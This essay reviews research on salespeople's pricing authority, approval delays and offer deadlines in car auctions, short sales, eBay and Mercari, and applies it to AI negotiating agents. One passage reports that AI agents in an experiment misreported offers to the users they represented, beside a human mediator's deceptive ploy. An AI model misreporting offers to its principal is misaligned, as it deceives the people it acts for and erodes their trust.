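The surveys disagree about whether companies do better when salespeople have more freedom over prices. Stephenson, Cron and Frazier (1979) compared 108 medical suppliers and found the lowest sales and profits among those that gave salespeople the most freedom. Frenzen and co-authors (2010) studied 181 German makers of machinery and electrical equipment and found that firms that delegated more performed better, especially in uncertain markets. Homburg, Jensen and Hahn (2012), in *How to Organize Pricing?*, surveyed 124 German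 companies and found the highest profits at intermediate levels of authority. This could reconcile the other two results if the medical suppliers had delegated too much and the machinery makers too little. Equally, struggling companies may let salespeople discount freely because they need the orders.

The finding on uncertain markets also seems to conflict with Lo and colleagues' finding that companies gave salespeople somewhat less authority where demand or technology changed quickly. Lo and colleagues attribute this to the kind of uncertainty, since a salesperson can find out what an individual customer wants but not where the whole industry is going. It might likewise make sense to give an AI negotiator wide authority when deals differ because customers differ, and less when the market itself is shifting.

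According to a University of Mannheim summary of the study by Homburg and colleagues, companies had higher profits and faster sales growth where sales, marketing and finance shared authority over the general approach to pricing. Finance can influence every deal without delaying any by helping to set the price list and discount limits in advance, so this finding does not support sending every large discount to finance.

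### Better prices without a wait

Phillips and colleagues used records of car loans to estimate what price discretion is worth. The lender worked through car dealers, who could change the interest rate on each loan within limits. The researchers used two methods to estimate how strongly customers reacted to the rate. One treated the rate as if it contained no private information about the customer, while the other separated out the part that the lender's usual rules could not explain, which presumably came from local bargaining. The two methods gave different results, which suggests that dealers were using what they knew about individual customers. The results did not differ in this way for an online lender that set all its rates centrally.

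On this estimate, the dealers' adjustments raised the lender's profit by about 11%, and a central system that calculated the best rate for each loan could have raised it by up to 20% more. Neither method would require waiting for approval, since the dealers could adjust rates on the spot and the central system would have set them in advance. But nobody tested the central system on real customers, and Phillips also worked for Nomis Solutions, which sells pricing software to lenders.

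A bank that takes away an intermediary's authority may also lose deals for reasons unrelated to delay, because dealers can influence which loan a borrower takes. Jiang, Wei and colleagues studied several banks that stopped letting dealers mark up interest rates and paid them a fixed percentage of the loan instead. The banks lost market share among borrowers with poor credit, whose rates fell, and gained it among borrowers with good credit, whose rates rose. Borrowers choosing for themselves would normally favour lower rates, so dealers seem to have steered them towards the loans that paid the dealers best.

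Software can also advise salespeople and leave the decision to them. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, worked with an aluminium retailer that sells to other businesses. They used past sales to model how each salesperson set prices. They then ran a field experiment in which salespeople preparing a quotation saw the price from their own model and could change their price in response.

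Profits rose, even though the model had no access to what the salesperson had just learned from the customer. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer attribute the gain to the model's consistency, since people price similar orders differently at different times. An immediate second opinion may therefore provide some of the benefit of deliberation that companies seek from an approver.

Columbia Business School, summarizing the research, adds that automation works best for common orders from repeat customers, while complex orders and new customers benefit from a human. An AI seller could use this distinction to decide which discounts to refer to a person. A large discount on a routine order might need no approval, while a small one for a new customer with unusual requirements might justify waiting for approval.

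### What is known about the delay itself

Lo and colleagues found that salespeople with more direct competitors had more authority over prices. They call costly delay a plausible reason, because salespeople with less authority have to ask for permission more often. But salespeople may also know more about rival offers than their managers, which would justify giving them more authority even if managers replied immediately. The survey did not record reply times, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

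Gangadhar's dissertation compares two vehicle dealerships in India over five years, covering 15,746 sales. One required a manager's approval for every discount throughout. The other did too until the third year, when it began letting salespeople give discounts without asking, up to the commission they had earned that month on extras such as insurance and accessories. It had been selling about 91 vehicles a month, and Gangadhar estimates that the change added about 36 a month, after adjusting for staff numbers and salaries.

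Quicker answers probably explain little of this. The dealership introduced the commission on extras at the same time, and it made salespeople pay for discounts out of that commission. Faster answers should also have helped from the start, but sales rose from 1,288 to 1,419 in the first year without approvals, and the big jump, to 3,343, came a year later. Anything else that happened at the second dealership could explain the result, since there was only one dealership on each side and there is no sign that Gangadhar assigned the change at random. Gangadhar also did not measure how long approvals had taken.

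*The Short Life of Online Sales Leads* (Oldroyd and co-authors, Harvard Business Review, 2011), a better-known source on speed in sales, links fast replies to online enquiries with greater success in turning them into sales prospects. This is only indirect evidence about approvals, because it concerns the first contact between a company and a possible customer. Someone who fills in a web form may have written to several companies and have no reason to prefer any of them, while a customer waiting for a discount has already chosen a product and spent time on the deal. The link is also a correlation, and companies that reply within minutes may have better salespeople.

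Companies that sell quoting and approval software also publish figures on deals lost to slow approvals. These figures should carry little weight unless the company explains how it obtained them. A business that buys such software often revises its price list and retrains its staff at the same time, so a later rise in sales may have little to do with faster approvals. The software company can also choose which customers to write about.

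Counts of deals lost to delay are also less reliable if they depend on the reason a salesperson enters after losing a sale, because blaming the approval process is more comfortable than admitting to a poor pitch. Recorded waits can mislead too, since a salesperson may claim to need a manager's approval only as a bargaining tactic.

A company could measure the effect of delay by moving a random half of discount requests to the front of the approvers' queue, leaving the approval rules unchanged, and counting how many requests in each half became deals. The difference would be due to the wait, provided the approvers did not become more lenient when they hurried. To detect a rise from 55% to 60% in the share of requests that become deals, the company would need about 1,500 requests in each half. An equipment maker with a few hundred sales a year would take a decade or more to collect them, but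 a company whose software agents negotiate thousands of small deals could have an answer within weeks.

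## Used cars and distressed homes: sales that wait for an absent party

About 15 million used cars pass through American wholesale auction houses each year, and their owners need not attend. When the bidding stops below an absent owner's minimum price, the auction house phones the owner to ask whether to accept, much as a salesperson asks a manager about a discount. Auction houses record every offer and answer, so researchers can follow referred offers in far more detail than a survey of sales managers allows. Waits were much longer in home sales after the 2008 financial crisis, when many homeowners could sell only if their mortgage lender agreed, and buyers often waited months for an answer.

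### A secret reserve price as a mandate

The buyers at these auctions are used-car dealers. The sellers are other dealers with surplus stock, or banks, rental companies and manufacturers with whole fleets to sell. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) describes how a sale works. The seller usually brings the car in several days early and sets a secret reserve price. The auction takes 30 to 90 seconds. If the highest bid reaches the reserve, the bidder gets the car. If it doesn't, the bidder can walk away or let the bid stand as an opening offer, which the auction house puts to the seller. The seller can accept, refuse or ask for more. If the seller asks for more, the auction house calls the buyer. The calls typically come two to three hours apart and continue until one side accepts or gives up.

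The reserve is a mandate, since the auction house may accept any bid that meets it without asking the seller. A call to the seller about a lower bid is a referral. If a bid is so far below the reserve that a call would probably be useless, the auctioneer may refuse it on an absent seller's behalf. An AI negotiator could also refuse offers below a set limit, so that its principal would see only those that need thought.

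Larsen's data cover 264,966 attempts to sell a car at six auction houses owned by the same company, between January 2007 and March 2010. About half of the cars belonged to dealers. Only 9% of the dealers' cars sold at or above the reserve, and for another 1% the bidder walked away at once. The other 119,291 bids went to the seller. Larsen's counts of where each negotiation ended are below.

| What happened to the bid | Share of referred bids |
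|---|---|
| Seller accepted it | 64.6% |
| Seller refused it | 19.0% |
| Seller asked for more and the car sold | 3.8% |
| Seller asked for more and the car did not sell | 12.6% |

Sellers accepted almost two-thirds of the bids that fell below the reserve price in their mandate. In those sales, the average reserve was $7,132 and the average bid was $6,003, so sellers took about $1,100 less on average than the price they had set a few days earlier. Their reservation prices, the lowest they would accept, must have been well below their reserves. A high reserve lets the seller see the bid before deciding, and perhaps ask for more.

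Only 23% of the sellers who asked for more than the bid sold the car in that attempt, for about $380 above the original bid on average. Many of the others may have preferred to keep the car rather than sell it at the original bid, so they weren't necessarily wrong to turn it down.

Most of these referrals involved hardly any wait. Larsen, Lu and Zhang (2021), in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, note that most sellers respond to the bid immediately after the auction, without a mediated call. The employee who makes the calls could have influenced that first answer in only about 20% of sales. The acceptance rate in the table is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a buyer has to wait until the afternoon.

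### Worthwhile deals that fail

About 35% of the negotiations ended in impasse. An impasse loses value only if the car was worth more to the buyer than to the seller, and the auction house doesn't know what the car was worth to either.

Larsen estimates buyers' and sellers' values from their behavior. A bidder drops out when the price passes what the car is worth to him, so the final prices of many similar cars show how buyers' values vary. Larsen infers sellers' values from their answers to the first bid. A seller who accepts must value the car at no more than the bid, and one who refuses outright must value it at no less. A seller who asks for more could value it above or below the bid, so Larsen can only put limits on sellers' values. For example, when the bid was about $1,000 below what the car's characteristics would predict, the answers implied that between 56% and 80% of sellers valued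 the car at less than the bid. He then calculates how many pairs would have traded if every worthwhile deal had gone through, and compares this with the number that did.

By this estimate, 17% to 24% of negotiations failed even though both sides could have gained, and these made up at least about half of all failures. The lost value was 17% to 23% of the possible gains for dealers' cars and 12% to 20% for fleet cars. For dealers' cars, the loss averaged $422 to $1,139 per negotiation, counting both successes and failures. *The losses from failed negotiations* (Larsen, 2019), a plain-language summary, compares this loss with the auction house's fees of about $300 per car.

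A seller can usually offer an unsold car again at a later sale, so a failed negotiation may only postpone the deal. The estimates probably allow for some of this, because a seller who refuses $6,000 presumably values the car partly by what it might bring at next week's auction. But Larsen does not model what happens after a negotiation fails, so he cannot say how many of the lost deals were replaced by later sales.

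Some worthwhile deals would fail even if every answer were instant. A seller who would take $5,500 has a reason to claim he needs $6,500, and a buyer who would pay $6,000 may believe him and leave. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when neither side knows the other's value, and it is uncertain whether a worthwhile deal exists, no voluntary bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. But Larsen finds that under the best possible procedure, this problem would cost only $9 to $59 per negotiation over dealers' cars. Most of the actual loss must come from the auction houses' procedure or from how people behave within it.

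Delay could be part of that loss, but Larsen does not separate it from hard bargaining. In his model, each side bears a fixed cost for every offer it makes, however long the answer takes. He suggests the loss may arise because buyers and sellers have settled into wasteful bargaining habits, because alternating offers are inherently wasteful, or because the theoretically best procedure is too complicated to use. He doesn't discuss buyers who find another car while they wait.

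His counts limit how many sales the waiting can have lost. Under the rules he describes, the seller's acceptance completes the sale, so the first bid can't lapse while the seller considers it. Delay should lose sales later, when a buyer who has already found another car turns down the seller's higher price. Buyers ended 37% of the failed negotiations over dealers' cars, or about 12% of all negotiations over them. Delay can't have ended more than that 12%, provided that the auction houses recorded buyers who had lost interest as having quit. The true figure is probably much lower, because many buyers must have found the price too high.

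The auction houses' records could give a better answer, because they include the time of every action. On sale days, a buyer's wait to hear the seller's price must depend partly on how many other calls the employee has to make, which has little to do with the car. A researcher could compare similar counter-offers that reached buyers quickly or slowly because of the employee's workload. If buyers turned down a larger share of the slow ones, the difference would be a good estimate of the harm from delay.

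### The people who make the calls

Some of the employees who relay the offers, called mediators, close far more deals than others. Larsen and his co-authors compared 119 mediators across 78,950 negotiations, each handled by one mediator throughout. A mediator at the 25th percentile closed 41% of negotiations, while one at the 75th percentile closed 75%.

Part of this gap arises because better mediators tend to get easier cases. A seller often has a regular mediator, and someone else steps in when that person is busy, so assignment is only partly random. After adjusting for the car, the bid, the reserve, the date, the buyer and the seller, the researchers still find a gap of 22 percentage points, compared with the roughly 6 points that chance alone would produce. They find no reliable difference in the prices mediators achieve.

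Larsen and colleagues conclude that good mediators bring the two sides to agreement faster, measuring speed in rounds rather than hours. The best third of mediators reached agreement in the first round 67% of the time, compared with 34% for the weakest third. When the first round failed, 40% of the best mediators' negotiations continued, compared with 64% of the weakest mediators'. If the weakest third had matched the best third's first-round success rate, their overall success rate would have risen from 47% to 73%, assuming nothing else changed.

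The negotiations lasted 5.9 hours on average, but a tenth ended within 20 minutes and another tenth took almost 20 hours or more. Each extra round means another call and possibly another wait of two or three hours. Good mediators may therefore avoid some losses from delay, although they may also just be better at judging what each side will accept. The study does not test whether good mediators reach people sooner.

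An earlier draft, *Mediation in Bargaining* (Larsen, Lu and Zhang, 2020), reports that male mediators took longer than female mediators and obtained higher prices, but closed deals just as often. This is weak evidence that somewhat longer negotiations don't necessarily lose many deals, because the men and women may have differed in other ways that offset any harm from the extra time.

The draft also describes a referral that never took place. A seller told the mediator he would accept $3,200. The mediator told the buyer that the seller wanted $3,600, and the buyer refused to pay more than $3,200. The mediator already had a deal, but he said he would have to check, then told each side that the other had accepted its offer. By pretending to wait for an answer, he let both sides feel that they had set the price.

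A mediator can do this because neither side hears the other. The AI agents in Pan and colleagues' experiment also misreported offers, but to the user they were supposed to represent. A mediator has divided loyalties, since the auction house mainly wants to complete as many sales as possible. If AI agents used the same trick, counterparties might learn to ignore claims that the principal needs time, and would be less willing to wait when the claims were true.

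### Home sales that need a lender's consent

A short sale is the sale of a home for less than the owner owes on the mortgage. Suppose a family owes $300,000 and a buyer offers $200,000. The family can't pay the difference, so the lender must agree to release its claim on the house in return for the sale proceeds. The family and the buyer can settle the price in an afternoon, but the sale has to wait for the lender to agree.

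The lender is a third party with a veto, like the auditors in Punjab, but here the buyer waits before the sale and can withdraw. The family does not negotiate on the lender's behalf or under its mandate, so this is not referral in the strict sense.

Several organisations may have to agree to the sale. Lenders often have another company, the servicer, administer a loan, and the servicer answers to whoever owns the loan. A second lender may also have a claim on the house, and an insurer may have covered part of the loan. The US Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees much of the mortgage market, said in 2012 that second lenders had been able to slow sales by negotiating for more money. These lenders could profit from the delay, unlike a manager who hasn't read her messages.

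The best-known figures on waiting times come from surveys of estate agents. In December 2010, the California Association of Realtors asked 2,150 members about their short sales. *Short sales fluster California Realtors* (Inman, 2011) reports that 63% said lenders took more than 60 days to approve or reject a sale in writing, and only 4% had an answer within 14 days. Forty-three percent said their most recent short sale had failed to close. *California Short Sale Snafus Worsen* (2011) describes a later survey in which 67% reported waits of more than 60 days.

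Estate agents are not neutral observers, because they earn nothing from a sale that falls through and may blame the lender for problems that they or their clients caused. *California Realtors Give Lenders Poor Grades on Short Sales*, in National Mortgage News, notes that the association did not say how experienced its respondents were or whether they had caused delays themselves. Many lenders complained that agents didn't understand what a short sale required.

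The 43% failure rate doesn't measure delay loss either, because some lenders rejected the price and some buyers may have failed to get a mortgage. There seems to be no reliable data on how many buyers withdrew during the wait, or why. A buyer might have found another house, or wanted to pay less because prices had fallen since the offer. If prices had fallen, a quick answer would have given the lender a better deal and the buyer a worse one.

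The surveys show one way the wait could destroy a sale without the buyer leaving. *Realtors say lenders squeezing short sale pipeline* (Long Beach Post) reports that more than 15% of the agents in the 2011 survey said the lender had foreclosed, taking the home because of unpaid debt, before the short sale could be completed. Some of these lenders may have decided that foreclosure would bring in more money. Others may have had one department reviewing the sale while another continued with the foreclosure. A firm with several AI agents could make the same mistake if one agent sells the goods while another's offer is waiting for approval.

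Transaction records would be better evidence, but the published totals leave out offers that lapsed and don't show how long the successful buyers waited. Fannie Mae, one of the two government-controlled companies that own or guarantee a large share of American mortgages, completed 69,634 short sales in 2010 and 70,025 in 2011.

Suppose that buyers stay interested for 100 days on average and that those still interested are equally likely to leave on any day. Then 74% would remain if the lender answered after 30 days, 55% after 60 days, and about 17% after six months. The 100-day average is an assumption, and finding the real one would require records of when buyers withdrew.

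### Deadlines for the lender

In April 2012, the FHFA ordered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to set deadlines for their servicers. *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to Streamline Short Sales to Help Borrowers and Communities* (FHFA, 2012) gives the main rules. A servicer had to respond within 30 days of receiving an offer and a complete set of documents from the homeowner. If it was still reviewing the offer after 30 days, it had to update the homeowner weekly and give a final decision within 60 days. Fannie Mae's version also required servicers to acknowledge an offer within three business days and to report missing information within five. It applied to offers and applications received from 25 June 2012.

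The deadlines were looser than they appear. Under Fannie Mae's version, a servicer could meet the 30-day deadline by telling the homeowner that the offer was still under review, so only the 60-day limit required a decision. The National Association of Realtors explained that the extra month was for cases involving other lenders or mortgage insurers. The FHFA's announcement did not say that a late answer would count as consent. The deadlines ran from the receipt of a complete set of documents, so a servicer could delay the start by asking for more paperwork. Agents in the 2011 survey had already complained about repeated requests. Punjab's government dealt with a similar problem by listing the documents that auditors could demand.

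The weekly updates might have helped even when they didn't speed up the decision. A buyer who hears nothing for six weeks may assume the sale has fallen through, while one who knows it needs only the insurer's approval has a reason to wait. Such updates would raise the survival probability S by lengthening the offer life rather than shortening the reply time. An AI agent could easily send them to the other side.

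Little evidence is available on whether the deadlines worked. *Recent California Real Estate Survey* (2012), a blog post on the Realtors' next survey, reports that the share of agents who said the lender had foreclosed before the sale could finish fell from 15% in 2011 to 8% in 2012. The share dissatisfied with lenders fell from 75% to 59%. One would expect both shares to fall if the deadlines had worked. But the deadlines had been in force for only a few months when the post was written, and some of the sales may have begun before they took effect. The deadlines also applied only to loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed.

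Lenders may have been improving anyway. In the last quarter of 2011, months before the deadlines took effect, servicers working with the two companies completed a record 32,000 short sales, 14% more than in the previous quarter, according to HousingWire's *Fannie, Freddie set new short sale timelines*. A convincing test would compare loans covered by the deadlines with similar loans that were not, before and after June 2012, and would count withdrawn offers as well as completed sales.

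### What the lender gains by checking

Lenders had good reason to examine these offers. In a short sale, the lender receives the proceeds, so the owner gains little from a higher price. An owner might accept the first offer just to finish the sale. A dishonest owner might sell cheaply to a friend, who could resell the house at its full value and share the profit. The FHFA promised further rules on property valuation and fraud by the end of 2012, but its announcement included no estimate of how much money these checks saved.

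In an invented example, a fair short sale brings the lender $200,000, a dishonest one $120,000, and foreclosure $160,000. If one offer in ten is dishonest, approving every offer at once yields $192,000 on average. If the lender instead examines each offer, catches every dishonest one and forecloses whenever a sale fails, it receives an average of $160,000 plus S × $36,000, where S is the share of buyers who stay through the review. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if S is above 0.89. If 45% of buyers leave during a 60-day review, S is 0.55, and the lender would do better to approve everything.

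That conclusion assumes that people would behave the same way if nobody checked. If owners knew that the lender approved every offer, more of them might sell cheaply to friends. If four in ten offers were dishonest, instant approval would yield only $168,000, and checking would be worthwhile whenever S exceeded one-third. A lender that catches few dishonest offers therefore can't conclude that its checks are useless, because the checks may be the reason there are so few.

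A lender could avoid part of the delay by valuing the house and setting a minimum price before a buyer appears, as a seller does at a car auction. Once an offer came in, the lender would only have to check the buyer's identity and any connection to the owner. The valuation would go out of date if prices changed quickly, so the lender would have to renew it from time to time.

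## eBay offers that expire after 48 hours

eBay records the time of every offer, so researchers have been able to test whether slow answers lose sales, which Larsen's study of car auctions could not show. Fong and Waisman (2025), in *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, used these records to estimate how buyers and sellers react when the other side is slow to reply. Their estimates imply that a seller who takes a day instead of an hour to make a counteroffer loses about one sale in seven. The slow party on eBay is usually the person who decides, not an agent waiting for instructions, so the estimates are about slow answers in general, not referral itself.

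### The rules and the usual outcomes

The records cover items listed between the end of May 2012 and the beginning of June 2013 under a feature called Best Offer. A seller listed an item at a fixed price and invited offers. A buyer could pay that price or propose a lower one, and the seller then had 48 hours to accept, refuse or make a counteroffer. The other side had 48 hours to answer each counteroffer, and each side could make up to three offers. Unanswered offers expired. The item stayed on sale to everyone else throughout. eBay raised the limit to five offers in 2017 and cut the response time to 24 hours in 2021.

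*Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) describes about 25 million of these negotiations. The average listed price was $95, and buyers' first offers averaged 61% of the listed price. Sellers accepted 33% of first offers, refused 40% and countered 27%. Overall, 45% of negotiations ended in a sale and about 55% in impasse, so about 12% must have reached agreement after further offers. The published version (2020) also reports immediate agreement in a third of cases, but *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* (Backus and Tadelis, 2020) gives 17%. "Immediate" means that the first offer was accepted, even if the seller took 47 hours to accept it.

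Fong and Waisman report that buyers turned down 55% of sellers' first counteroffers, and that 72% of these refusals were offers the buyer let expire. About 40% of sellers' first counteroffers therefore expired, compared with only 7% or 8% of buyers' counteroffers by the same calculation. Most of the buyers who let an offer expire had probably lost interest and saw no reason to decline it. Others may have meant to accept and forgotten, but the two cases look the same in the records.

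Another 4% of sellers' counteroffers ended because someone else bought the item before the buyer answered. This is the closest the eBay data comes to measuring the deals buyers lose when they have to consult someone. If these buyers would otherwise have reached a deal about as often as other buyers, roughly 30% of the time, they lost just over one deal to faster rivals for every hundred counteroffers sellers made.

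### Telling a busy seller from a reluctant one

Fong and Waisman measure delay as the time between one side's offer and the other side's counteroffer. Half the counteroffers came within about an hour and a half, and a fifth within ten minutes. The averages were longer, at 5.4 hours for sellers and just over six for buyers, because a minority took most of a day or more.

The exponential pattern from the first section fits these times poorly. With an average of 5.4 hours, it predicts that 3% of replies come within ten minutes and 11% take more than 12 hours. About 20% actually came within ten minutes, and 15% of sellers took more than 12 hours. People seem to answer either almost at once or when they next look at their messages.

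In a simple comparison, buyers were 20 percentage points more likely to refuse a counteroffer that took 24 hours than one that came within a minute. But part of that gap may have other causes. A reluctant seller may both answer late and ask too much. The item may also have a scratch or a rare feature that both sides can see in the photographs but that is missing from the researchers' data.

Fong and Waisman separate the effect of the wait from these causes by using each seller's delay in an earlier negotiation, with a different buyer over a different item. For example, a seller who usually answers within the hour might be travelling this week. On Tuesday she takes ten hours to answer an offer for a lamp, and on Wednesday nine hours to answer an offer for a coat. The person who wants the coat knows nothing about the lamp. If slow answers on earlier items predict failed sales of later ones,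 the likely reason is that busy sellers kept buyers waiting. Economists call the earlier delay an instrumental variable. Fong and Waisman use the size of the seller's earlier price concession in the same way. They also adjust for each buyer's and seller's usual behavior, so a seller who is always slow and stubborn doesn't distort the result.

The method fails if a seller's eagerness to sell changes from month to month. A seller who needed money in May but not in June may answer everything more slowly in June and also hold out for a higher price. Fong and Waisman can't rule this out, but their results barely change when the earlier item comes from a different product category, when neither side is negotiating over anything else, or when the counteroffer came without a message.

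The adjustment also made the estimated effect of delay on sales about two-thirds larger. If reluctant sellers explained the link between delay and failure, removing their influence should have weakened that link.

### What a slow counteroffer does

The coefficients Fong and Waisman report are the effects of multiplying the delay by about 2.7, although they describe them as the effects of doubling it. The table converts those coefficients into effects for particular delays, compared with a counteroffer that takes one hour. The conversion relies on their model's assumption that each doubling of the delay has the same effect.

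| Seller's counteroffer takes | Buyer refuses or lets it expire | Buyer counters | Buyer accepts | Item sells to this buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | −3.4 points | +3.0 | +0.6 | +2.4 |
| 2 hours | +1.3 | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| 6 hours | +3.4 | −3.0 | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| 24 hours | +6.0 | −5.2 | −1.1 | −4.2 |
| *Average for all delays* | *56%* | *26%* | *15%* | *30%* |

The statistical margin of error on the 24-hour effect on sales is less than one point either way, but the figure also depends on the assumed curve. Data from sellers who replied within 5.4 hours give the curve some support, because each doubling of the reply time had nearly the same effect on their sales as in the full sample. The early hours therefore matter most, and more sales are lost in going from one hour to six than from six to 24.

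Sellers who took longer got slightly higher prices when they did sell. By the same conversion, waiting a day instead of an hour raised the price by about $2 on a buyer's average opening offer of $121. Out of a hundred counteroffers, the seller would gain about $2 on each of 26 sales and lose four others. The delay would therefore leave the seller worse off if each lost sale was worth more to them than about $13, or 8% of the average final price. Someone clearing out a garage would usually lose by waiting, but a dealer with thin margins might not.

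By contrast, when a buyer took longer to make a counteroffer, the seller became more likely to accept it and less likely to counter again. Refusals also rose slightly. The overall chance of a sale didn't change, and there was no clear effect on the price. The exception was items listed for less than about $30, where a delay 2.7 times as long lowered the chance of a sale by 3.5 percentage points, from an average of about 60%. This may be because sellers don't think such cheap items are worth another day of haggling.

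These results leave out the losses most relevant to referral. The data include a delay only if the slow party eventually made a counteroffer, so they miss offers that expired before the seller answered and items that another buyer took while someone was thinking. The estimates also leave out slow acceptances. A seller who accepts after 30 hours completes the deal as surely as one who accepts after one hour, as long as the buyer then pays. With a fixed 48-hour deadline and a typical answer time of an hour and a half, the survival probability S of the current offer is high, and delay instead reduces the other side's willingness to keep negotiating.

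Delay can explain only a small part of the failed negotiations on eBay. Fong and Waisman's estimates imply that if every seller who made a counteroffer had replied nine times as fast, cutting the typical wait from an hour and a half to ten minutes, about three more counteroffers in a hundred would have led to a sale. Sellers counter only 27% of first offers, so this would add less than one sale per hundred negotiations, about 55 of which fail.

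### What the other side reads into a wait

Fong and Waisman think buyers may treat a slow answer as a sign that the seller won't give way. They draw on Cramton's 1992 model, in which people who stand to gain more from a deal are in more of a hurry to close it. By that logic, a seller who takes a day to answer must be fairly content to keep the item, so haggling is probably a waste of time.

The timing of the replies offers some support. A wait of more than six hours had a smaller effect if the original offer had arrived between midnight and five in the morning, when the recipient was probably asleep. Sellers who listed items above the usual price for similar goods also took longer to answer, and buyers who opened with low offers took longer to counter. But eBay's records don't show what buyers were thinking, and some may have lost interest or bought the item elsewhere during the wait. Cramton's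 model also predicts that worthwhile deals close within two offers, but 13.7% of successful negotiations took at least three.

If people leave because they take silence for stubbornness, AI negotiators could lose fewer deals by sending progress updates like those the FHFA required for short sales. Updates would help much less if people leave because another seller has the same item.

An agent's pause can also reveal more than a person's. When a human seller on eBay is slow to reply, the buyer can't tell whether the seller is stubborn, asleep or at work. But if an agent answers most offers within seconds, the buyer can infer from a delay that the latest offer fell outside the agent's mandate. The buyer could use this to work out the seller's limit and adjust the next offer.

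The method behind the eBay estimates picks out delays that carry over from one negotiation to the next, such as those of a seller who is busy or offline. Referring an offer to a principal who is in meetings all afternoon causes the same sort of delay, for reasons unrelated to the offer. The estimates fit less well when the principal takes a day because the offer is hard to judge.

### Deals that fail although both sides could gain

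Freyberger and Larsen (2025), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, use the offers people accept and refuse on eBay to infer limits on what an item is worth to each side, as in the car study. For the median product, they estimate that 37% of negotiations end in impasse even when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. In a 2021 version of the paper, the estimate was 43%.

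Larsen's figures for wholesale cars, converted to the same basis, imply that between a fifth and just over a quarter of worthwhile negotiations failed. eBay bargaining therefore looks more wasteful, though the methods and goods differ. Some of the eBay failures, like those for unsold cars, may only postpone a deal, and the 37% includes failures from every cause, not just delay.

### Buyers who walk away after the seller agrees

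An agent can also refer a deal to its human after the other side has agreed to a good price, to get final approval to pay. Kuno (2026), in *Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining*, studied a market where that wait was risky. On Mercari, a large Japanese marketplace for second-hand goods, buyers in 2020 and 2021 asked for discounts in the public comments under a listing. A seller who agreed lowered the listed price, but the buyer did not have to buy the item, and anyone else could buy it at the new price.

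Kuno looked at 12,451 listings for the same model of used iPhone. When a seller accepted an offer, the buyer who had made it did not buy the phone 37% of the time. Some of these buyers had found a better deal, while others may have been too slow and lost the phone to someone else. When the offer did not include a promise to pay immediately and the original buyer did not complete the purchase, another buyer bought the phone within a day and a half in 69% of cases.

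If phones sold at a constant rate, that figure would imply that offers last about 31 hours on average. An agent that obtained a discount at 6 p.m. and waited until 9 a.m. for approval would find the phone still available about 62% of the time. The true chance is probably higher, because the 69% excludes phones that the original buyer bought and because fewer people shop at night.

About 41% of the messages with offers promised immediate payment. For the same discount, sellers were 27 percentage points more likely to accept an offer with this promise, about the same effect as raising the offer by 20% of the listed price. Buyers who made the promise were 9 percentage points less likely to walk away afterwards. Part of the difference may come from the kind of buyer who makes the promise, since an eager buyer may also write more politely or have a better record on the site. Still, sellers seem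 willing to accept a much lower price in return for certainty.

An agent that still needs approval can't honestly make such a promise. It might have to pay more for the same phone, even if its principal answered within minutes and no offer expired. The principal could avoid this by approving an amount before the agent makes an offer. eBay has since introduced a feature that charges the buyer automatically when the seller accepts, which makes prior approval more important.

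Kuno simulated a market in which every buyer had to commit, so none could look elsewhere while bargaining. Sellers gained and raised their listed prices, while buyers ended up worse off. The overall benefit still rose by about 138 yen per listing, or 1% of the average listed price.

### Limits that answer at once

eBay sellers can avoid some waits by setting two prices in advance. eBay calls them the "minimum offer amount" and the "auto accept amount". Suppose a seller lists a camera lens at $200, with a minimum of $130 and automatic acceptance from $170. The site refuses an offer of $120 and accepts one of $175 straight away, and the buyer in the second case pays $175. The seller has to answer only offers between the two limits. Buyers can't see the acceptance limit.

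The two prices form a mandate, like the reserve price at a car auction. The software can accept a good offer at three in the morning, but it cannot sell the lens for $129 or agree to anything else. This lets a principal get instant answers without giving an agent open-ended authority.

In exchange for this speed, the seller gives up the chance to ask for more, and a buyer who offered $175 might have gone to $185. The value of that chance depends on how often counteroffers succeed. In Fong and Waisman's data, about 30% of sellers' first counteroffers led to a sale, at an average of 29% above the buyer's opening offer. On those averages, a counteroffer beats acceptance only if keeping the item is worth at least 88% of the opening offer to the seller (0.30 × 1.29 + 0.70 × 0.88 ≈ 1). Sellers tend to counter low offers, so the chance of a sale may well be better when the opening offer is already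 good. Still, the calculation shows why a seller who badly wants to sell might set a low acceptance limit.

Mercari's *How does Offer work for sellers?* describes a version that can also bargain. The seller sets a minimum price, and the software accepts any offer within the permitted range. If an offer is too low, it replies with a single counteroffer. This removes another wait, but the seller must decide beforehand how low the software can go.

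Fong and Waisman exclude automatic replies from their response times, so their results don't show whether sellers who use these limits sell more. Their estimates for human replies suggest that the gain from speed alone would be modest for a typical item. It should be larger for a seller with hundreds of listings, who would otherwise have to answer every offer personally.

Instant refusals also help buyers guess the seller's minimum. If a buyer offers $125 for the lens and is refused within a second, then offers $135 and gets no reply, the minimum is probably between the two. The seller could hide the minimum by making the software wait before each reply, but might lose some impatient buyers.

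Best Offer negotiations are about price alone, so a company can easily write the mandate as two numbers. The packaging machine deal in the discount example also involved payment over two years, and a supplier might accept a lower price in return for a later delivery date or a shorter warranty. A company could still set limits for such deals by giving each term a value in money and letting its agent accept any package worth more than a certain total. It would have to work out those values before the first offer arrived, and a person would have to handle any term it had not priced.

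## Exploding offers for jobs and companies

eBay gives all its users the same time to answer an offer, but in most markets whoever makes an offer also decides how long it stays open. Some of the shortest deadlines on record come from American federal judges hiring law clerks, the young lawyers who assist them. A clerkship can open the way to elite legal jobs, and judges compete for the best students. Avery, Jolls and colleagues (2001), in *The Market for Federal Judicial Law Clerks*, surveyed judges and students because the hiring had become so frantic. Their figures therefore show how short deadlines can get, not how short they usually are. The students decided for themselves, so the surveys don't measure referral, although a few students did ask for time to consult someone.

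### How much time judges allow

A student in the survey said one judge's offers were good for fifteen minutes, and another student had to answer before hanging up the phone. A follow-up paper, *The New Market for Federal Judicial Law Clerks* (Avery, Jolls and colleagues, 2007), quotes a student who landed after a 35-minute flight to find three voicemails from the same judge. The judge made an offer in the first, urged a quick reply in the second and withdrew the offer in the third.

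The follow-up also asked students how long they had to answer their first offer.

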